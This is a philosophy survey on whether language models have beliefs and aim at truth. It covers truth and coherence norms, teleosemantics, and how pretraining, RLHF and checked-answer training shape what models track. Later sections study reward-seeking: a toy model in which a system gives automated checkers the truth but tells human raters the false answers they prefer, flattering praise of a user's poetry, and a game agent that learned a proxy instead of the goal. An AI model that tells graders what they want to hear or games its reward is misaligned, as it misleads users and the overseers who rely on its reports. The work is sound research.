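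Another is perception. If a camera feeds a model images of its surroundings, the model's internal states can respond to what is there, much as human beliefs respond to what people see. Processing images is not enough. A model trained on text and pictures from comic books would not perceive anything, because the pictures are not connected to the world in the right way.

Developers could also choose the training text for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish this from using text that merely happens to be mostly true, in which case the function of the model's states is still to match text. If the developers selected true text because they wanted a truthful model, being truthful is arguably part of the states' function.

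They themselves raise a doubt about the first two of these routes. Human raters reward what they *believe* to be true, and a camera conveys only how things appear. The doubt about raters is serious if training determines a state's standard. Suppose most raters believe the myth that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A model that repeats the myth gets a higher reward than one that corrects it, so a state representing the myth does what the training rewards. The reasoning that denied beliefs to the pretrained model would then imply that the state's standard is approval and that the fine-tuned model has no beliefs either.

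Hofweber and colleagues leave the question open and observe that people face similar problems, since perception may also connect us only to appearances. The comparison makes it harder to exclude fine-tuned models, but it also weakens the case against pretrained ones, because most of the text they learn from was written by people reporting what they believed. If raters' opinions are close enough to the truth for a model's states to be held to a standard of truth, it is not obvious why writers' opinions would not be.

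Rewards based on checked answers largely avoid the problem with raters, because a common mistake gets no reward as long as the stored answer is right. By the criteria of Hofweber and colleagues, such training more plausibly makes truth the standard than RLHF does. But it works mainly in mathematics, programming and other subjects where a program can check the answers, and it would be strange if a model could have beliefs about algebra but not about geography.

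### From the truth norm to norms of coherence

Hofweber and colleagues focus mainly on coherence norms, which concern how a person's beliefs should fit together. One such norm is that nobody should believe both *p* and not-*p*. Others apply to credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. For example, a person with a credence of 0.9 that it will rain should have a credence of 0.1 that it won't.

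It is not obvious why a language model should be coherent. It learns from text by millions of people who contradict one another, and a model that contradicts itself in the same way may have learned that text accurately. Hofweber and colleagues contrast such a model with people, whose evidence can conflict but is about a single world. That world contains no contradictions, so people who want to represent it should avoid them too. A purely pretrained model represents the text, so this norm does not apply to it. It may even give both a statement and its negation a credence above 0.5, if credences are measured by how readily it says yes or no.

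Once truth is the standard for a model's states, the norms of truth and evidence follow. For example, the states should be consistent, because *p* and not-*p* cannot both be true. Anyone who believes both has at least one false belief, whatever the world is like, and so violates the truth norm.

The argument for credences is similar but needs some arithmetic. If truth is the goal, a credence should be close to 1 when the proposition is true and close to 0 when it is false. The Brier score measures how far a set of credences falls short of this. For a proposition and its negation, it is

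Brier score = (*v*(*p*) − *cr*(*p*))² + (*v*(not-*p*) − *cr*(not-*p*))²

where *cr* is the credence and *v* is 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in *p* and also 0.6 in not-*p*. Whichever is true, its score is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, it would score 0.50 whichever is true. The incoherent credences are therefore certain to be less accurate than these coherent ones. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that this holds generally: for any credences that violate the axioms of probability, some coherent credences are more accurate however things turn out. Coherent credences do not have this defect. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model whose states aim at truth ought to have coherent credences, for the same reason that people ought to.

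This derivation depends on truth being coherent, which may not hold for every subject. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, distinguishes consistency, the absence of contradictions, from a stronger kind of coherence in which truths support one another through inference. He argues that truths about values mostly lack this stronger coherence. The derivation is therefore safest for ordinary factual matters. A model may still have to avoid contradicting itself about values, but it could not rely on inferring missing moral views from the ones it already has.

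Language models may also be unable to satisfy the norms. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that any next-word predictor will make incoherent probabilistic predictions, which leave it open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is sure to lose money. For example, a bettor with credences of 0.6 in both *p* and not-*p* would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if *p* and another $60 for a ticket worth $100 if not-*p*. She would spend $120 and get back $100. If Goldstein is right, no next-word predictor fully meets the coherence norms. The norms could still apply to language models, as they do to humans, whose credences are never perfectly coherent either.

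Hofweber and colleagues apply some norms of rationality to fine-tuned models. They think that norms for changing beliefs over time do not yet apply, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. When developers edit a model to correct a false belief, the change comes from outside and is not the model's response to a reason. On their view, a model could have beliefs that ought to be true and consistent even if no norm required it to revise them in light of evidence. Philosophers who hold that beliefs must be regulated for truth, or must respond to evidence, will doubt that such states are beliefs.

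It is difficult to test whether a fine-tuned model lives up to the coherence norms. If it gives inconsistent answers, it may be failing to be rational or succeeding at its earlier task of matching inconsistent text. To tell which, researchers need a model whose pretraining text has a known degree of coherence, and nobody can check a normal training collection for this. In a companion experiment with Xiang Zhou, Hofweber and colleagues therefore trained a new model on partly artificial text whose coherence they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They think this largely supports the idea that rational norms have an effect on models. But the probabilities of a system that only matched its text would also track the text's incoherence, so the result hardly distinguishes the two explanations. When the researchers updated the model's beliefs, the results also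 fell far short of what ideal reasoning from evidence would produce.

### Hernandez Flowerman's argument from the nature of belief

Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, reaches a broader conclusion. She divides views of belief into three classes:

- Some philosophers deny that there are any norms of belief, in any sense.
- "Mere constitutivists" accept a norm of belief but think it holds only in a trivial or purely conceptual way.
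- "Normativists" think that the norm has more substance than this.

She argues that if either mere constitutivism or normativism is correct, language models cannot have beliefs, given how they are built. She draws the same conclusion about intentions.

Papineau is a good example of the first class, and Glüer and Wikforss are close to it. Wedgwood is a normativist. Games illustrate mere constitutivism. A bishop must move diagonally in chess, but this rule gives someone who isn't playing no reason to move diagonally. Hanson (2025) argues in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)* that constitutive norms characteristically allow this kind of escape, which she calls "jurisdictional". If the norm of belief is like this, it applies to whatever has beliefs and to nothing else.

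Both arguments start from the idea that belief comes with a norm, but they give different reasons why the models lack beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues point to the purpose of the training, so on their view different training can make belief possible. Hernandez Flowerman points to the models' structure. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but usually not its basic design, so a structural obstacle would probably rule out belief in chatbots as well as in the pretrained models they come from.

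Her conclusion is surprising in the case of mere constitutivism. If the norm is trivial, it applies to any system that has everything else required for belief, so the norm by itself excludes nothing. For her conclusion to hold, something about the structure of language models would have to prevent them from having the state to which the norm applies, and it would have to be something that toddlers and animals do not share. Shah and Velleman, for instance, require only states that the system treats as true and that are regulated for truth to some extent. Whether a language model has such states is partly a question for experiments, and classifying the views cannot answer it in advance.

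### Indifference to truth

Other critics start from what chatbots say. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. An example is a student who hasn't done the reading and wants to sound knowledgeable. Hicks and his coauthors distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth.

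"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT clearly produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they presumably match what it is designed to do, which is to produce text that seems human. The text will often be true, because people write more truths than falsehoods, but it can still be bullshit, since a human bullshitter can also be right more often than chance.

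The first half of this argument would apply equally to a rock, as Hicks and his coauthors recognize. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, is designed to produce text that looks like an attempt to state facts. The second half relies on the idea, shared by Hofweber and colleagues, that the purpose of a system's training determines what its states or outputs aim at. But Hicks and his coauthors describe that purpose as imitating human speech and give little weight to training that rewards true answers. Their description fits pretraining much better than it fits training in which a program rejects wrong solutions, however human they sound.

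Even if the charge of bullshit is fair, it does not show that chatbots lack beliefs. The student who bluffs about the book still believes that he has not read it. A speaker who is indifferent to truth may even know what is true and choose to ignore it. Showing that chatbots lack beliefs would also require showing that nothing inside the model is sensitive to truth, and the purpose of its outputs doesn't establish that.

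Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that whether a language model bullshits depends on the particular system. She defines bullshitting as answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Language models can do this, she argues, but with suitable guardrails they need not. Fisher designed the definition for things without minds. It can apply to a language model but not to the wind, because only the model's output serves as a contribution to a conversation, as when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and it answers "Paris". An advantage of her definition is that it depends on what a system does before answering, which researchers can study, rather than on whether the system cares about truth.

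The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more cautious than Hicks and his coauthors. He recommends remembering that chatbots work by next-token prediction when describing them, since humanlike descriptions can lead users to overestimate or underestimate them. "Believes" ordinarily applies to agents that interact with the world and whose beliefs can be checked against it. He therefore denies that a language model on its own is a true believer, but he thinks the word becomes more appropriate when the model is part of a larger system that uses tools or takes in more than text. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar exception for perception, but Shanahan's condition concerns what the system can do now, so the purpose of its original training matters less. Many chatbots already search the web, run programs and accept images, so by his criterion the word suits them better than it suited text-only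 predictors.

### Beliefs about tokens

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's states represent the world, which Hofweber and colleagues grant. They hold that words have meaning only when a speaker has suitable intentions and beliefs about what the words mean. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. These attitudes can be implicit, so she need not be able to describe them, but they hold that a language model lacks even implicit ones.

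One of their reasons is that language models "are trained to predict tokens" from start to finish. They conclude that any implicit beliefs a model might have are about statistical correlations between tokens. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on memories of the subway. They argue that a language model has no memories of Jackson Heights, only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

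Those who make this argument also point to the way a model encodes text. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or baseball. They add that the same kind of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, and that nothing in the vectors indicates which kind of data they encode.

The point about "bat" is correct only for each token's initial vector. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explains, that vector passes through a long series of computations, called layers, before the model makes a prediction. The layers take the surrounding tokens into account, so the vectors for the two uses of "bat" soon differ. This does not prove that either vector refers to an animal, but the model still has the information needed to tell the uses apart.

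Learning to predict tokens is also only part of how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, there may be no text to match, and a model can get the full reward for solving a mathematics problem in a way nobody has written down. This does not fit Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of fine-tuning as more token prediction, with human feedback determining the "correct" continuation.

Their claim also creates a difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues. Suppose a pretrained model does represent how often "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is". The more accurate this representation is, the more it helps the model match the text, so the representation's standard of correctness comes very close to truth. Pretraining would then be training for truth about one subject, the text. The argument would rule out at most beliefs about the world beyond the text, and a pretrained model might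 still have beliefs about text.

### From the training objective to the standard of correctness

Each premise of the original argument has critics, and the first, that belief has truth as its standard, has the most. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and finds that almost all allow language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, to have beliefs. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory, which does not mention a standard of correctness, a person believes *p* if she is inclined to act in ways that would get her what she wants if *p* and her other beliefs were true. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that people attribute beliefs from stable patterns of behavior. We say that a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming believes that eating meat is wrong, and we take it back if she turns out to be pretending.

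Stalnaker's definition of belief is nearly the same as Velleman's definition of acceptance, the attitude that belief shares with pretending. Velleman would therefore say that a language agent that meets Stalnaker's definition may only be accepting things, like the child who plays at being an elephant. The case of the friend supports him to some extent, because we withdraw the attribution when we discover the pretense, even though the behavior was the same. Rejecting the premise also creates a problem for anyone who wants to hold models to the truth norm. If belief has no built-in standard, a model may have beliefs, but its false ones would not be defective simply as beliefs. Papineau would accept this result and say the same about people.

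The premise that pretraining is for matching text seems true if "for" refers to the loss that training reduces. Ruyant makes the related argument in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers constructed, and does not directly represent the world. If "for" refers to what the developers want, the premise is less secure. A company that pretrains a model usually plans to turn it into an assistant that answers questions correctly, and does the pretraining partly so that the assistant will know things.

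This ambiguity is a problem for the argument's most important premise, which links a state's standard of correctness to the purpose of the training. If the loss determines the purpose, choosing true text doesn't make truth the purpose, because the model still learns only to match the text it receives, and Hofweber and colleagues would lose one of their three exceptions. If the developers' intentions determine the purpose, the exception stands, but ordinary pretraining may also qualify whenever the developers do it to build a truthful assistant. The argument needs a notion of purpose that counts selecting true text as training for truth but doesn't count pretraining a future assistant. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that what makes truth the standard for internal states needs more explanation.

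Another odd consequence of the appeal to intentions is that two identical models could differ in whether they have beliefs. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same library of reference books. One chose the books because they are accurate, and the other because they were cheap. The resulting models have the same weights and give the same answers to every question. On the view of Hofweber and colleagues, the first may have beliefs and the second does not. Defenders of historical functions can accept this, as they can accept that Rosen's 15-year-old world contains no believers. But then nobody could find out whether a model has beliefs just by studying the model, because they would also need to know why the company chose the books.

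One can hold that belief has a standard of correctness without holding that training supplies it. Shah and Velleman accept that belief has such a standard, but on their account the people who attribute beliefs apply it, so training doesn't need to supply it. A model's training might explain why its states are or aren't regulated for truth, but it would not settle by definition whether they are.

The dispute about purpose also bears on whether language models have representations at all. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the challenge that models do not represent the world because they are not trained to. Both this challenge and the argument of Hofweber and colleagues rely on an inference from the score that training improves to the nature or purpose of a model's internal states. That inference is weak even on Millikan's definition of function, since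 training may keep a particular state because it is true, if being true is how it helps improve the score.

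## How a system can come to track truth without being trained for it

A system can track truth because doing so helps it reach some other goal. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use this point against the claim that a program which only predicts words cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. Their example is an investor who cares only about her returns but still has beliefs about how companies will perform, which help her decide what to buy. Similarly, being able to tell truth from falsehood might help a language model predict the next token.

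The argument relies on decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. In its standard form, an agent has probabilities, which represent her beliefs, and utilities, which measure how much she cares about each outcome. She combines them to pick the option with the highest expected utility. If her probabilities are badly off, she will tend to pick options that turn out worse, even though truth is not one of her goals.

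Levinstein and Herrmann also give an example closer to text prediction. Someone forecasting coin tosses sees only heads and tails, but she can base her forecasts on hypotheses about the coin's bias, which is a latent variable, meaning one she never observes directly. Text has latent variables too. A written list of moves in a board game doesn't show where the pieces are, but their positions determine which moves can come next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity, identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

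Tracking truth can help a system predict text, but this does not prove that any particular chatbot tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann think that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Still, we can say more exactly when a good predictor has to track the facts behind a text.

### What a good predictor has to keep apart

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, starts with a set of possible situations that affect what people write. An encoding gives each situation an internal code, and it may give two situations the same code. The lowest average loss that any predictor can reach with a given encoding is

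lowest loss = H(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + I(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*)

where *Y* is the next token, *C* the text before it, *W* the situation and *X* the code. H(*Y* | *C*, *W*) is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even when one knows the situation, so no encoding can reduce it. I(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*) is the information about the next token that the encoding throws away by merging situations. It is zero if and only if the encoding merges only situations that lead to the same predictions in practically every context in the training text.

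Suppose the guidebooks discussed by Hofweber and colleagues cover two equally common kinds of town. After "At the river," the next word is "cross" 90% of the time where the bridge is open and 10% of the time where it is closed. Otherwise it is "turn". A model that distinguishes the two kinds of town can reach an average loss of 0.325 on this word. A model that treats them alike can do no better than give "cross" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. Ignoring whether the bridge is open therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by 0.368.

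The theorem partly supports Hofweber and colleagues. No guidebook mentions their two bending streets, so a model can't lower its loss by distinguishing a city with the bends from one without them. But when a difference between cities does affect the guidebooks, the best predictor must be sensitive to it. Pretraining therefore favors tracking much of the world, though only the parts that affect text.

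The result describes the best possible predictor and does not show that ordinary training finds it. It also treats the code as a function of the situation itself, which assumes that the relevant information reaches the model. Dalla Riva tested the theory on small networks, with languages as the "situations" and translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto* as the text. As he widened the range of contexts drawn from *Alice* and the *Manifesto*, the number of language groups an ideal encoding had to distinguish rose from one to five.

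He predicts that when training favors simple encodings, a model will first lose the distinctions that improve prediction least, such as the difference between two rare diseases that writers seldom discuss. He also predicts that even a model that fits its training text perfectly can fail when users ask about differences it didn't need to predict that text. Adding examples to the prompt doesn't give a model with fixed weights any distinctions it lacks.

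What people believe also affects what they write. Dalla Riva counts cultural and informational facts among the situations, so a good predictor has to track opinion as well as truth. In Williams's example, the Polish capital moves to Kraków almost unnoticed, and for a while opinion is nearly all that matters for prediction. More often, the truth helps with prediction because it explains why writers who checked for themselves agree and what happens to people who are wrong. A story about a traveler who wrongly thinks a bridge is open will probably go on to describe her finding it closed. To predict that story well, a model needs to keep the state of the bridge separate from what the traveler thinks about it.

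### Whether one state can have two functions

Hofweber and colleagues could accept all this and still say that, by Millikan's definition of function, the function of a model's internal map is to match text, since training keeps the map because it lowers the loss.

A thing can have several functions at once. A heart pumps blood, which brings oxygen to the tissues, which keeps the animal alive. Selection kept hearts for all three effects, and a heart produces the later effects by producing the earlier ones. Similarly, a language model's internal state can help predict text by representing how things are. If it does, representing how things are and helping to predict text are both functions of that state.

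The standard of correctness for a part seems to come from what that part contributes, because later effects also depend on everything else. A heart malfunctions when it stops pumping. If an animal with a healthy heart starves, the heart has failed to keep it alive but has not malfunctioned. By this reasoning, an internal map is wrong when it gets the streets wrong, even if the model predicts the text perfectly. A mechanism can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform, so the map with two falsely straight streets could be a mistake, provided that training kept the model's way of making maps because the maps usually matched the city.

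Training can keep a state that is only correlated with something useful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. So we can't infer what a state tracks from the training objective. Training on text might produce states that track truth, and training on true answers might produce states that track something else.

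There is also some doubt about whether training is a form of selection. Natural selection works on a population of organisms that reproduce, whereas gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly adjusts one set of weights. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) nevertheless describes gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training meets the condition set by teleosemantic theories, which hold that representations must come from a selective process similar to evolution. This seems right for the purpose at hand, because selection matters to these theories as a way to explain why something exists by what it does. Gradient descent supports the same kind of explanation, since it changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. Treating training as selection also fits Papineau's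 view that selection can happen within an individual's development.

### The comparison with evolution

Animals track many truths even though natural selection favors only survival and reproduction. Levinstein and Herrmann quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind." If a state could be a belief only when truth was the goal of the process that produced it, the objection to language models would also count against human beliefs.

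But selection does not always favor true belief. Levinstein and Herrmann mention work by Rory Smead on situations in which organisms gain an advantage by misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction. Sometimes beliefs aren't worth having. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober and others have modeled when an organism should learn from its environment before acting and when it should not. If the environment never changed, for instance, a fixed response could work just as well and would save the effort of learning. A language model's nearest counterpart to a fixed response is memorization. *Physics of RL*, a blog post about reinforcement learning, describes the extreme case, in which a model memorizes a table of good actions for every training environment.

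Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), looked for false beliefs that evolution favored because they were useful. They excluded errors that come only from limited information or limited brains, which evolution tolerates but doesn't favor. They also excluded cautious behavior, since an animal can run from every rustle in the grass without believing that each one is a predator. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions qualified, such as people's flattering views of themselves. This suggests that evolution has favored false beliefs less often than the usual examples imply.

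McKay and Dennett's distinction between a false belief and a policy of action also applies to chatbots. If raters prefer answers that praise the user's poetry, a model could earn their approval by internally representing a mediocre poem as excellent, or by representing it as mediocre and praising it anyway. Only in the first case would the model have something like a positive illusion. Because both cases earn the same reward, pleasing falsehoods in a chatbot's answers are poor evidence of false states inside it.

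The number of tasks may also matter a good deal. Dalla Riva cites a 2015 result by Donald Hoffman and colleagues that selection for a single task generally favors perceptions that do not match the world. An organism with one task can safely confuse any situations that call for the same response. In 2022, Berke and colleagues found in simulations that selection for many tasks favored accurate perceptions, presumably because a confusion that is harmless in one task is harmful in another. A language model's training text contains a vast number of contexts, each in effect a separate prediction task, so in this respect pretraining is more like the conditions that favor accuracy.

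Approval affects what people believe, too. Teachers praise children for answers the teachers think are right, and someone who doubts what all his friends believe about politics may lose friends. We still say that a child who learned geography for praise has beliefs about geography. But people also get corrections that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Someone who touches a hot stove thinking it is cold will burn her hand, even if all her friends agree with her. In RLHF, the reward is only predicted approval, so the comparison with people is weakest there. It is stronger when a program runs the model's code, because faulty code fails even if it looked good to a reader.

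### A checker and raters who are sometimes wrong

Modern training combines checked answers with human approval, and the mixture affects what a system learns to track. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions. A checker that is always right scores a share *v* of the answers, and human raters score the rest. Each rater gives a point to an answer that matches her own opinion, which is right with probability *r*.

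Suppose that training can produce either a state that follows the truth or a state that follows the raters' opinion, and that this state determines every answer. The truth-following state gets all the checker's points, plus the raters' points whenever the raters are right. The opinion-following state gets all the raters' points, plus the checker's points whenever opinion is right. Their average scores are

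truth-following: *v* + (1 − *v*)*r*

opinion-following: *vr* + (1 − *v*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives *v*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *v*)(1 − *r*), which simplifies to

difference = (2*v* − 1)(1 − *r*)

The truth-following state therefore scores higher exactly when the checker handles more than half of the questions. The reliability of the raters only affects how large the difference is. If the raters are right nine times in ten, the scores are as follows:

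| Share of questions scored by the checker | Truth-following state | Opinion-following state | System that can tell the graders apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1 |

The last column is for a system that can tell which grader will score a question. It gives the checker the true answer and the raters the answer they believe, so it never loses a point, even though one in ten of its answers to raters is false. To do this reliably on new questions, it must represent the truth, the raters' opinion and the difference between the two graders. Training that rewards approval can therefore produce a system that tracks truth and also tells raters what they want to hear. Tracking the truth is even a selected function of the state that does it, because training kept that state for being right on the checked questions.

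The example is simplified. Real checkers mostly cover mathematics and programming, so a system could tell the graders apart by subject and never track the truth about history, where only raters score it. It could also get full marks on familiar questions by memorizing answers. But the example shows that a system can both seek approval and track truth. There is some evidence that training produces approval-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to please its grader, although vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

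### When the score rewards a guess

Even a checker that never makes a mistake may reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If it gives no points for "I don't know" and deducts none for a wrong answer, a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

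Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential language-model tests they examined used this kind of all-or-nothing grading. The tenth, WildBench, has another language model score answers from 1 to 10, but admitting ignorance may score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing useful.

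Their proposal is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. They choose a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile only if the expected score, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), is above 0. Multiplying by the positive number 1 − *t* turns this condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right, *p*, is above the threshold, *t*.

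With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model's confidence is 80 percent, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, so it should say "I don't know". At 95 percent, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or half a point, so it should answer. A threshold of 0 removes the penalty and restores ordinary grading. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

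The change in grading also changes which internal states are useful. Under ordinary grading, a model gets its best expected score by giving the answer most likely to be right, whether that chance is 30 percent or 99. With a stated penalty that varies from question to question, it also needs a rough estimate of that chance to decide when to answer. A state that carried this information would look much more like a credence. The score would also reflect the evidential norm better, since it would reward suspending judgment when the evidence is too weak for the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. They leave open whether existing models would pass.

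### What varied training favors

Developers train models on many kinds of tasks, partly so that the models can handle new ones. Berke's simulations suggest that this variety should favor tracking the world, but it might also favor learning how graders work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Arguments about how training changes a model have so far been mostly qualitative, and such measurements would give researchers a common way to test them.

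An earlier, separate toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about how to earn reward. In each environment (a type of task and a way of scoring it), a model can succeed either by reasoning about what will earn reward or by using a task-specific skill, and either method could work perfectly with enough training. Practice in one environment also helps somewhat in similar ones. Suppose reasoning about reward initially gives better results on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as the task-specific skills do. Then each added environment strengthens it, and with enough environments it comes to dominate even if it was rare before training.

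These results came from equations and simulations, not from training language models. The post also makes some assumptions that it calls unrealistic, such as that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a model that reasons about reward. More important for the question of truth, a commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

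Finding out what is true is another such general strategy. A model can use the same methods to check claims in medicine, law and engineering, just as it can use the same methods to work out what graders want in many kinds of tests. The strategies also overlap, because a model that seeks reward needs accurate information about its graders and, when they are well informed, about the questions. Varied training therefore seems likely to make a model better at tracking truth, but it could also make the model less likely to report the truth when a grader prefers something else.

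### From tracking truth to having beliefs

Tracking truth is not yet believing. The width of a tree's rings varies with past rainfall, but the tree has no beliefs about the weather. Goldstein and Levinstein ask what more a system needs in order to represent the world, and they find five conditions in the main philosophical theories:

- The system has internal states that carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
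- These states help to cause what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in ways that are familiar from everyday psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent, as when a model's internal arrangement of colors resembles the relations between the colors.
- Their capacity to carry information arose through a process of selection.

They argue that language models meet all five conditions. If they are right, this is a strong reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think models have information only about tokens. It is less effective against Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that models represent the world but deny that truth is the standard for those representations. Only the selection condition bears on their argument, because if training kept a state for carrying information about the world, that state has failed at something when the information is wrong.

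Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that chatbots have beliefs. They say that nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that chatbots have these suggestive but not decisive. They also mention that language models may differ so much from familiar minds that there is no definite answer to whether our concept of belief applies to them.

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2025 book manuscript *Going the Whole Hog* argues directly from what ChatGPT can do. It answers questions and makes suggestions, the argument goes, so it has beliefs and desires. The same approach could also be used to argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. Answering a question, unlike reciting a line in a play, normally involves trying to say something correct. If ChatGPT really answers questions, it aims at truth in this everyday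 sense, whatever score its developers used to train it.

This argument has the advantage of treating chatbots as we treat people, whose beliefs we recognize without knowing how their brains developed. But a skeptic will doubt that ChatGPT is trying to be correct when it answers questions. A talking clock tells people the time when they ask, and it isn't trying to do anything. Even if ChatGPT aims at correct answers, Owens's point about guessing still applies, because a quiz contestant can aim at the right answer without believing the one she gives.

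In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common ways of explaining away the appearance of belief in chatbots and find neither decisive. One appeals to training history and the other to failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's, the tutor should doubt that she understands arithmetic. Skeptics likewise doubt that a chatbot has an ability when it fails at a task it ought to manage if it had that ability.

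Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have another explanation. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters, so the problem lies more in their input than in their reasoning. People make systematic mistakes as well. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people who know the story answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. A false answer from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that nothing inside it tracks the truth, especially if the same model answers a reworded version of the question correctly.

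The other way is to offer a different causal explanation of what chatbots say, for example that they only continue text in likely ways. Grzankowski and colleagues object that both kinds of argument tend to beg the question. This seems fair when the argument is just that a chatbot predicts words and so has no beliefs. The causal explanation competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs only if a word predictor cannot have beliefs, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. One could equally say that humans are only organisms that spread their genes and so have no beliefs. The objection is less fair to Hofweber and colleagues, who argue that predicting text excludes belief rather than assuming it. Their argument starts from a premise about what sets a state's standard of correctness, and a critic has to show what is wrong with that premise.

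Grzankowski and colleagues favor the modest view that if a system behaves as if it has beliefs, we have some reason to say that it does, unless we learn something that defeats that reason. They limit this view to states that require relatively little of a mind, such as beliefs and desires, and recommend more caution about consciousness. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone writes to a pen pal for a lifetime without meeting them. Harnad thought that if the pen pal turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind for that reason alone.

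A machine that learned from human letters would write as if it had beliefs whether or not it had any, so its letters are weaker evidence of belief than a stranger's would be. Better evidence would be behavior that is hard to learn by imitation, such as the pen pal changing its mind for good reasons about matters nobody has written about.

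## What responding to evidence requires

Many philosophers hold that anything that could never change its mind in light of evidence would have no beliefs. This condition on belief is separate from the truth norm. Whether a belief is true depends on the world, while evidence-responsiveness is the capacity to revise a state rationally when evidence bears on it. Helton observes in *The Revisability View of Belief* that a philosopher can accept either one without the other. Beliefs might be revisable because the believer needs to be consistent, even if they don't aim at truth. Or they might aim at truth even though some of them can't be revised to reach it.

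This condition concerns what a language model can do with evidence now, whereas Hofweber and colleagues ask what the model's training was for.

### Helton's argument from what believers ought to do

Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that people can always revise a belief when they have strong enough evidence against it. Revising a belief can mean giving it up, suspending judgment or just becoming less confident. People must be able to do this with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have, but they need not be able to do it at will. For example, people can recognize a friend's voice without deciding to.

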